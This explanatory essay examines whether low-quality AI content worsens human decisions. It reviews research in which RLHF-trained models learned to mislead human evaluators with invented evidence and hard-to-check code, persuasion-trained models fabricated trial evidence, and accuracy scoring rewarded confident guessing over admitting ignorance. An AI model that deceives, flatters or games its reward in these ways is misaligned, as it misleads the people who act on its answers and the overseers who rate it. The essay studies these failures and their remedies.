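# Can low-quality AI-generated content degrade human decision-making at scale?

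## What the question asks and what its terms mean

"AI slop" is the everyday name for low-quality AI-generated content that looks finished, usually produced in bulk and unchecked. Most complaints about it concern clutter, such as feeds full of strange cat videos and search results full of filler. A more serious worry is its effect on people's judgment. In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that sloppy AI "convinces lots of people to make more mistakes", whereas AI that produced less slop would help everybody make fewer. He was thinking mainly of AI developers who adopt bad safety measures because an AI argued well for them, and he called the whole idea conjectural. But the claim as he worded it would apply equally to a patient choosing a treatment or a programmer choosing a software library. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "slop" and "more" mean.

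The AI in question is mostly language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and write answers by repeating this prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, stress that nothing in this task checks whether a sentence is true. Models are often right because reliable statements are common in the training text, but they are also more likely to produce a false statement if it is common there. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, though "confabulation" is more exact because models don't perceive anything.

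Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Often a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, does most of the rating. Developers can use this process to reward true answers, but they can also accidentally reward whatever else raters like.

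An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its users and developers want, including telling them the truth. Demski thinks "alignment" is too broad a word for the failing he has in mind, and prefers to talk about coherence. A coherent model's beliefs fit together, so if it gets a fact right in one conversation, it also gets it right in the next. It also corrects its mistakes instead of defending them, and recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

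### What people mean by slop

The programmer Simon Willison, in *40 posts tagged “slop”* on his weblog, defines slop by how it reaches the reader, as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". One of his examples is a summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed in May 2025, which attributed invented books to real authors. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from King Features, and nobody at the owner reviewed it because they assumed that King Features had an editorial process. Merriam-Webster, which made slop its word of the year for 2025, defines it by the content itself, as low-quality digital content produced with AI, usually in quantity. A Bluesky user whom Willison quotes defines it by effort, as something that takes more human work to consume than it took to produce.

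The word "slop" can also describe content that AI did not generate. The writer Ryan Broderick, whom Willison quoted in 2024, applied it to the marketing of a superhero film and to Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of her songs, because he thought they felt forced on people.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any strict definition will work, and offer a family resemblance instead. Typical slop looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and its makers can produce it for a mass audience. They also defend it, arguing that people want more content than other people can supply, and that critics have dismissed popular art as low-quality before and later come to value it. That defence seems fair for a cat video, but it is weaker for a work memo or a medical answer, where the reader is trying to find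 something out.

"Low-quality AI-generated content" can mean at least three things. Willison's definition is content that nobody asked for and nobody checked. The term can also refer to a style, the stock phrases and familiar rhythms by which practised readers recognise machine prose. A third meaning is bad reasoning in polished prose, where a half-formed idea is presented clearly and confidently. These often occur together, so it is often reasonable for a reader to skip anything that sounds machine-written. But they don't always. A person can ask for an answer, get it in plain and pleasant English, read it carefully, and still come away believing something false.

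Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to break the notion into parts that one can measure. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven qualities under three headings:

- Information utility: density (how much the text conveys for its length) and relevance.
- Information quality: factuality and bias.
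- Style quality: structure (repetition and templates), coherence and tone.

Coherence in this list means only that the text is well organised, which is a much smaller thing than Demski's coherence.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged whether each text was slop, and marked the passages that bothered them. They marked much the same passages, with overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80 depending on the pair of editors. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was low partly because only about a third of the texts were labelled slop, but a statistic that allows for this was also low (0.07 to 0.21).

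Across all the texts, the strongest predictors of the slop label were irrelevance, thin content and tone. Factual errors were not among the significant predictors in news articles. In short answers to queries, factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors, which makes sense, because someone who asks a question cares more about a correct answer than about lively wording. A text can therefore be called slop without containing a false statement, so a count of slop can't be used as a count of errors. Slop is also hard to count. Shaib and colleagues gave their guide to three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini), which labeled between 3 and 8 percent of the texts as slop, while the editors had labeled about a third. The models' agreement with the editors was about what chance would produce.

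Ordinary usage leans even further away from error. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 Reddit posts and comments from six forums, all containing the phrase "AI slop" and all written between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted what people said into four themes, with a count for each:

| Theme | Count | Most common complaint or remark within it |
|---|---|---|
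| Defects in the content itself | 305 | Visual faults, such as fused bodies and melted faces (108) |
| Platforms and their algorithms | 110 | Feeds full of repetitive material (43) |
| Resistance by users | 103 | Blaming particular people or companies (60) |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68) |

Li and Banks conclude that slop is AI-generated content with built-in defects, which audiences argue over and platform incentives help to spread. One of these defects, factual distortion, came up 39 times, less often than enjoyment or moral transgressions such as scenes of animal abuse (92), and far less often than visual faults. Some of the 39 instances were still serious. One poster described parents who gave up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements.

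The 39 is weak evidence of how often slop misleads people. The forums dealt mostly with images and video, so visual faults were bound to dominate. A more serious problem is that people use the word for content they have seen through. Somebody who believed a fabricated article had no reason to go on Reddit and call it slop. A study of complaints is therefore least likely to pick up the content that people believed, which is the most likely to spoil their decisions. The copy-editors, similarly, could mark only the errors they recognised.

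### Lies, propaganda, bullshit and careless speech

AI-generated text can be used for lying, which means asserting something one doesn't believe, or for propaganda, which uses truths or falsehoods to move opinion. Most slop has neither purpose. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found more than a thousand AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight, according to Marina Adami's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* (Reuters Institute, 2024). Most seemed to be run for advertising money. The exceptions included 170 sites that belonged to a Russian disinformation network.

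The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who fits the advertising sites better. In his essay *On Bullshit*, the bullshitter wants to affect an audience and is indifferent to whether what he tells them is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this indifference into a number. For each statement they record two things about a model. The first, p, is the probability that the model assigns to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. The other, y, is 1 if the model claims in its reply that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is then

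BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. If a model asserts what it rates as likely and denies what it rates as unlikely, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it systematically asserts the opposite of what it rates as likely, r is close to −1 and the index is again close to 0, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as tightly as an honest speaker's do. The index approaches 1 only when the claims have nothing to do with p.

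An honest mistake also scores low on this measure, because p itself is wrong but the model's claims still match it. The index depends on a multiple-choice probability being a good reading of what a model "believes", which is open to dispute. Even if it is a good reading, the distinction makes little difference to the person who gets the answer, since a wrong dose of medicine does the same harm whether the model was lying, mistaken or indifferent. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because better knowledge would help a model that is sincerely wrong but not one whose claims ignore what it knows.

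Liang and colleagues also name several forms of machine bullshit: empty rhetoric (fluent wording without content), weasel words (qualifiers that avoid any firm statement), unverified claims (confident assertions without support), sycophancy (insincere flattery or agreement) and paltering (literally true statements used to mislead). Paltering probably matters most for decisions. For example, a sales assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. People agree on these labels about as poorly as they do on slop. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 again means chance agreement.

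Wachter and colleagues think that "bullshit" is slightly unfair to current models. Developers do train them towards truth, among other goals such as helpfulness and safety, so their output is not wholly unconcerned with it. They propose the term careless speech. This is text that a model produces in reply to a factual prompt, that comes across as authoritative or factually correct, and that has at least one of these faults:

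- factual errors or inventions
- reliance on a single viewpoint where several are well established
- missing context, so that a correct statement misleads
- no sign of uncertainty where there should be one
- no references for factual claims
- references that do not rest on the text they cite
- inaccurate summaries of sources

In one of their examples, from December 2023, Microsoft's Bing assistant was asked why Boris Johnson had faced indictment. It described a political scandal and linked to an article in the *Financial Times*, but Johnson had not been indicted. The article discussed the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and the answer confused the two men. Assistants have changed a great deal since 2023, so the example illustrates the fault well but doesn't show how common it is now.

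Wachter and colleagues worry most about subtle errors that only an expert would catch. Sandra Wachter told Adami that such errors slip past because people who watch for falsehoods look for an agenda. Errors with no agenda behind them can turn up anywhere, including in places where a person would have no reason to lie.

The harm may be to a single reader, who ends up with a false belief and perhaps acts on it. It may also be wider and slower, as false statements enter reference works, people repeat them, and later models learn from them. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this slower harm with a case that involved no AI. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up single words in a dictionary and putting them into English sentences, and few people looked closely enough to object. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT for Scots in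 January 2024, it also produced something like English written in an accent. They take this as a sign that the model has already learned the error from the encyclopedia. They may be right, but one conversation is weak evidence.

### Which cases fit the claim

An output can cause a mistake in the way Demski describes only if it is both wrong and convincing, meaning that a reader is likely to accept it as correct whether or not it is. Four cases show that the word "slop" corresponds only loosely to this combination.

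| Case | Do people call it slop? | Convincing? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ugly fake image that fools nobody | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bland but accurate summary | Often | Yes | No |
| A fluent proof that assumes its conclusion | Only after someone finds the flaw | Yes | Yes |
| A true article in machine style | Often | It depends on the reader | No |

Only the proof fits completely. In his own work, Demski would describe a technical problem to a model and get back a plausible-looking proof that, on close analysis, assumed in one of its steps what it was supposed to establish. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs he briefly believed, and he took longer to find the holes in o1's. These models date from 2024, and one researcher's experience with them doesn't show what current models can do in mathematics. But such a proof illustrates the fault very well, because everything a reader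 can check quickly is in order.

By Willison's definition, however, the proof is not slop, because Demski asked for it and reviewed it. The popular definition thus excludes the output that best fits the claim, and "convincing but wrong" is a more accurate name for that output. The difference matters for filtering. David Caswell, who applies generative AI to news products, told Adami that platforms would learn to hide slop as they had learned to hide email spam, which was once out of control. He may well be right about junk websites, but his comparison does not cover a wrong answer that somebody requested, because a platform's spam filter does not sit between people and the assistant they consult.

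The other cases can still do some harm. An image or advertisement that fools nobody in one audience may fool plenty of people in another. In 2024 thousands of people went to the centre of Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after an AI-generated website had promoted it. The accurate summary takes some time to read, and if it leaves out the one caveat that mattered, it is no longer accurate in any useful sense and becomes careless speech. A reader who has learned to distrust the style may reject the true article. That harm comes from the slop around the article, and it differs from the harm Demski was talking about.

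### What counts as a worse decision

Decisions can get worse in several ways, and a study that measures one may miss the others. The obvious way is that people make mistakes more often.

People may also make fewer mistakes with AI advice but lose more money from them. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions alone and gets 20 wrong, at a cost of $10 each. With AI advice, the same person gets only 10 wrong, but one of those mistakes costs $1,000. The error rate halves, while the total cost rises from $200 to $1,090. Most experiments report average accuracy, which would show an improvement in this case.

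Or accuracy may stay the same while confidence rises, so that people who are right 70 percent of the time feel 90 percent sure. The decision itself is no worse, but harm follows because people who feel sure are less likely to look something up, ask a colleague or suspend judgment (decline to answer when unsure).

Whether people make "more mistakes" also depends on the baseline, which is the accuracy they would have had without the AI output in question. At least three baselines are possible: no AI, better AI, and today's AI. In an invented example, a person answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly alone and 70 with today's assistant, and would answer 85 correctly with a more reliable one. Today's assistant leads to ten more correct answers than no AI, but fifteen fewer than better AI. If next year's assistant makes errors that are harder to spot and the score falls to 66, the person does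 worse than with today's assistant but still better than alone. People who disagree about whether the assistant is harmful may therefore agree on all these figures and be using different baselines.

Demski's wording leaves the baseline open, but his reasoning suggests he is comparing sloppy AI with better AI. He assumes that the leading developers will race ahead anyway, and he would rather they did so with less sloppy systems. The claim that sloppy AI leaves people worse off than better AI would is the easiest version to defend, since almost any fault counts as a loss relative to a system without it. Steven Byrnes objected in reply that sloppy AI is then just another name for AI that does not work very well. The claim that sloppy AI leaves people worse off than no AI at all is much stronger. It requires that wrong advice leads people to give up more correct answers than they gain from right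 advice.

The comparison with no AI is also not clear-cut, because people without an assistant rarely work from memory alone. They search the web, which now contains a good deal of AI-generated text, or ask someone who has read some of that text. A control group that answers questions unaided in a laboratory is a reasonable but imperfect approximation of a world without AI assistants.

### The argument as a set of premises

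Several steps separate the observation that models sometimes confabulate from the conclusion that human decision-making gets worse at scale, and each could fail independently.

1. Models can become more convincing without becoming more correct.
2. People follow convincing but wrong output, at least often enough to matter.
3. The output reaches real decisions, in places where a mistake costs something.
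4. The errors add up across many people.
5. The losses exceed the gains from accurate AI output.
6. The decline goes unnoticed, or people notice it too late to correct it.

A narrow version of the claim is that convincing but wrong AI output makes some people's decisions worse, in some settings, than they would have been without it. This version needs only the premises about convincing models, people who follow them and real decisions. The premise about models can be weak, because the claim requires only that some outputs are convincing and wrong, not that training is widening the gap between convincingness and truthfulness. Demski believes that convincingness has been outpacing truthfulness, which would make the problem grow with each generation of models, but the narrow claim could be true even if he is wrong about the trend.

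The alarming version of the claim is that AI output leads a whole society to make worse decisions than it otherwise would, without the society noticing. This version requires all six premises, and the additional three are of quite different kinds.

How errors add up depends on whether people decide separately or pool their judgments. If a thousand people each choose the wrong treatment, there are a thousand harms, whether or not they all got the idea from the same model. A shared source makes a large difference when people pool their judgments, as in votes, markets and second opinions. Independent mistakes tend to point in different directions and partly cancel, but correlated errors, which many people make together because they share a source, do not. For example, a second opinion is worth little if both doctors asked the same assistant.

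The premise that losses outweigh gains is hard to assess because the same assistant misleads some people and corrects others. The net effect depends on how often the assistant is right, how much harm each mistake does, and the baseline for comparison. Someone could accept that errors add up, and even that they are correlated, but still reject this premise because accurate answers are so much more common.

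A decline in decision-making is harmful even if everyone can see it, but concealment would make it last longer. People usually find out that advice was bad through ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the AI that shows whether an answer was right. If a model recommends a software package that does not exist, the installation fails within a minute, unless an attacker has registered the name, which has become a known form of attack. But if it recommends a flawed safety measure, the flaw may take years to show. A weak form of the concealment premise assumes only that feedback is slow and people are busy. A stronger form assumes superhuman persuasion, meaning AI that changes beliefs or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions, so that people explain away even good feedback.

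The alarming version is less likely to be true than the narrow claim because it depends on all six premises, while the narrow claim needs only three of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 51 percent chance that the narrow claim's three premises were all true, and about a 26 percent chance that all six were. The 80 percent is arbitrary, and the true figures surely differ from one premise to the next. Some premises are also easier to test than others. An experimenter can measure in an afternoon how many people follow wrong advice, but effects on a whole society are harder to test because nobody can observe the same society both with and without low-quality AI content.

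## How training can make wrong answers more convincing

A model can become more convincing without becoming more correct if the people who rate its answers during training can't always tell right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has to intend this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how it happens by separating three quantities that are easy to run together:

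- Correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- Human approval is what ordinary raters give after a few minutes with an answer.
- The training reward usually comes from a reward model, the second model that stands in for the raters. Developers use it because training involves far more answers than people could rate.

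The reward model learns only from the ratings, so it picks up the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. If raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training produces more agreement, even where the raters are wrong. Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which a model became more sycophantic after training meant to make it helpful.

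An invented example shows how raters can approve more of a model's answers even when the model has not become more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters accept 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so they approve 45 + 20 = 65 answers. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, and raters accept 60 percent of them. Approval rises to 45 + 30 = 75, but the model still gets 50 right. Wrong answers now make up 40 percent of what the raters approve, up from 31 percent.

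The same 75 approvals could have come from a real improvement. If the raters had stayed as hard to fool as before and the model had got 70 questions right, they would have approved 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A developer who looks only at approval can't tell these two models apart. The incentive to be right also shrinks as wrong answers become more persuasive. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one at first raises the chance of approval from 40 to 90 percent, but later only from 60 to 90.

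Training can teach a model to be right or just to sound right, depending on which is the easier way to win raters' approval. Being right is probably easiest when the model can work out the answer and raters can check it. If the question is too hard for the model and the raters are in a hurry, sounding right is easier.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when no one has designed the reward to produce it. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the question. They used two tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently.

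In the question-answering task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question about it and two possible answers, and had to pick one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, were small even for 2024.

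Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for question answering. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other was based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

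Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, evaluated the answers to questions, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they were paid more for correct judgments. Each task used 250 questions.

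Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely improved.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

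The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty can't explain the result. This is the same effect as in the invented example, but with real people. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect was not limited to a few easily misled people.

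The model's outputs changed in ways that fit the mechanism. Before training, it often began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it kept to one line of argument and invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics. Its programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on running tests. One evaluator ran four tests, all of which passed, and was certain that the program was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

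Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on the true reward, meaning correct answers or programs that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, this was partly because the reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often found the arguments weak and marked themselves unsure. A model can evidently also become more correct without becoming more convincing, and people then benefit less from it than they could.

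Findings from experiments with deliberately faulty AI may not carry over to ordinary training. Other researchers had built a detector that uses a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a hidden cue. The same kind of detector did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained in the normal way.

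### How realistic the experiment was

The question-answering half of this evidence is weaker than it looks. While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The code had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so training could only teach it to sound right.

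They then reran the general-reward version, this time giving both models the full passage, using a newer language model (Llama 3.1), and prompting it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original run it had slipped from about 52 to about 50 percent. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as the training reward going up while true accuracy goes down.

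When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward hacking did not return. So the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, but something else in the new setup, perhaps the model or the prompt, was enough to stop accuracy from declining. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the problem discussed here, because it excludes runs in which reward rises and accuracy stays the same, as happens in the invented example.

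The programming result has held up better. Length limits cut off roughly 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique for the forum LessWrong, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. They did not rerun any of the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three settings.

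In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it. They withheld the passage from the reward model deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document, which is a fair description of much real rating work. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either choice, and a developer who has the source document would normally let the reward model read it.

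The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, but little evidence of how often that is the case in commercial training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say misleading behaviour has already appeared in products optimised on feedback from users rather than paid raters. Their rerun gives some reason for optimism, because a more capable model with the right information earned more reward by being right.

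Liang and colleagues, who devised the Bullshit Index, found a related change in a different setup. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In their Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering all became more common. All of these except paltering are faults of wording, and an answer can contain weasel words and still be correct, so the results are evidence of misleading style more than of error.

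### Training a model to persuade

RLHF rewards persuasion by accident, but some developers now have reasons to reward it deliberately, for instance in models that negotiate or sell. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied how such training affects honesty, using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913.

In each game, a small model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B) plays the prosecutor and a larger one (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) plays the juror. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction, and after each turn the juror reports a probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Any evidence the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list counts as a fabrication, which makes dishonesty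 much easier to measure than in open debate.

The training made the models more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who began at a 10 percent probability of convicting, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Training produced less dishonesty against a neutral juror, who began at 50 percent, than against the stubborn one. By the end, 73 percent of games against the neutral juror contained false information, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The dishonesty also carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the model played an estate agent or a nutritionist.

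Across 8,800 games, logical appeals and several other legitimate strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies with the strongest association. The reward did not distinguish between honest and deceptive strategies, so training could settle on whichever was easiest to find.

Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims from the arguments were true facts about the case. One such claim, from the 1804 trial of a man who shot a supposed ghost in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. As training went on, the models mistook more of the same fabrications for real evidence, and they did so even more often when asked in the middle of their own argument. A remedy aimed only at deliberate lies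 would therefore miss some of the problem.

They tried several remedies, with quite different results:

- Instructions that listed the honest and dishonest strategies, and practice on honest examples beforehand, helped at first. Under a reward for belief alone, the dishonest strategies soon came back.
- Extra training in spotting fabrications made the models almost perfect at spotting them and left the number of dishonest strategies about the same.
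- A penalty in the reward for each dishonest strategy worked much better. Combined with the instructions and with honest examples written by a stronger model, it cut dishonest strategies per game by 72 percent for the 4B model and 60 percent for the 8B model. Persuasiveness still improved, by 31 and 48.5 percent.

Training with the penalty made the models more honest and more persuasive. They were still less persuasive than models trained on belief alone, so someone who cares only about winning would leave the penalty out.

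The juror was an AI model, so the figures don't show how much more often people would believe the fabrications. The same model also identified the dishonest strategies, both for the penalty and for the final count. Some of the improvement may therefore be dishonesty that it no longer detected, which would repeat the approval problem with a machine as the rater. The penalties reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of fact, which are the greater worry for anyone who acts on an answer.

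### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

When questions have known answers, developers can score a model on how many it gets right instead of relying on human approval. This rewards correctness directly, but it also encourages guessing, because the model earns nothing for saying it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and three different dates for his birthday. All six answers were wrong, and an honest answer would have been that it didn't know.

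The tendency to confabulate begins before any human feedback. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors. No pattern connects a person with a birthday, so the model can't work out a date it hasn't seen. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make such errors about capital cities, which the text mentions repeatedly.

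Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring works against this. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. The preprint that accompanied OpenAI's article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

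Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. The first guesses and, on average, gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers "I don't know" 40 times and gets 60 right and none wrong. The first scores higher on accuracy, but most people who had to act on the answers would prefer the second. Kalai and colleagues give a real case from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

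Accuracy scoring increases the number of wrong answers and removes the admissions of doubt that would have prompted readers to look elsewhere, even if it doesn't make any single wrong answer more persuasive. Training can also make a model worse at estimating its own uncertainty. The preprint reproduces a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was correct, but afterwards they matched less well.

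### Whether training can be repaired

All of these faults come from what the training rewards, so a developer could in principle change the reward. According to the preprint, confabulation is not inevitable in a finished model. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never confabulate. But it would be of little use, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer must give up to reduce confabulation.

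Scoring that takes account of abstention subtracts points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example above scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the one that abstains when unsure scores 60. Kalai and colleagues would state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

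The researchers tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced correct answers, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. They report that open rubrics reverse this incentive, and that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini under them. This is good evidence that a different score would favour more careful models. The experiment changed the scoring and the instructions but did not retrain any model, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after training on such scores.

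Another proposal is to collect feedback after the consequences are known. A rater who has just read some investment advice can judge only whether it sounds sensible, but a year after following it he can report whether he lost money. A thumbs-up right after the answer doesn't count, because the user hasn't acted on it yet. The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Wen and colleagues trained comparison models on the true reward, which was given only after every test had been run on the models' programs, and these models misled people much less. But programs can be tested in seconds. The results of a medical treatment might take years to appear, and they would depend on much besides the advice.

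Developers could also reward answers that are easy to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, the prover-verifier game, in which a capable model must produce solutions that a less capable one can verify. In principle, this discourages the tangled programs and smooth but invented evidence that Wen and colleagues saw, because an answer gets no reward if the checker can't follow it. But the check has to cover what matters. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also relied on an easy check, two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed the rest.

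## What people do when AI advice is wrong

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge whether an answer was correct, but someone who asks an assistant for help is usually trying to get something else done and may never think to judge the answer. To study how such people respond to wrong advice, researchers have to control when the AI is wrong, and most have done so by making it wrong on purpose. These experiments can measure how people respond to errors, but not how often people encounter them in ordinary use.

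### Puzzles with a secretly faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who attempted 9,593 puzzles in total. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

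Participants with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each of their seven puzzles, and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The first experiment was in a university laboratory, with 238 people who had the assistant and 121 who did not.

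| | No AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Consultations after which people followed its answer | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

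Many of the people who followed the assistant's wrong advice would have made a mistake without it, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the damage than the 79.8 percent. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, averaged over all the puzzles, but people asked for advice on only 52.8 percent of them. If the assistant made no difference on puzzles where people didn't consult it, then every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer caused about 27 additional mistakes (14.3 / 0.528). That is still a large effect, but it's about a third of what readers might infer from the 79.8 percent.

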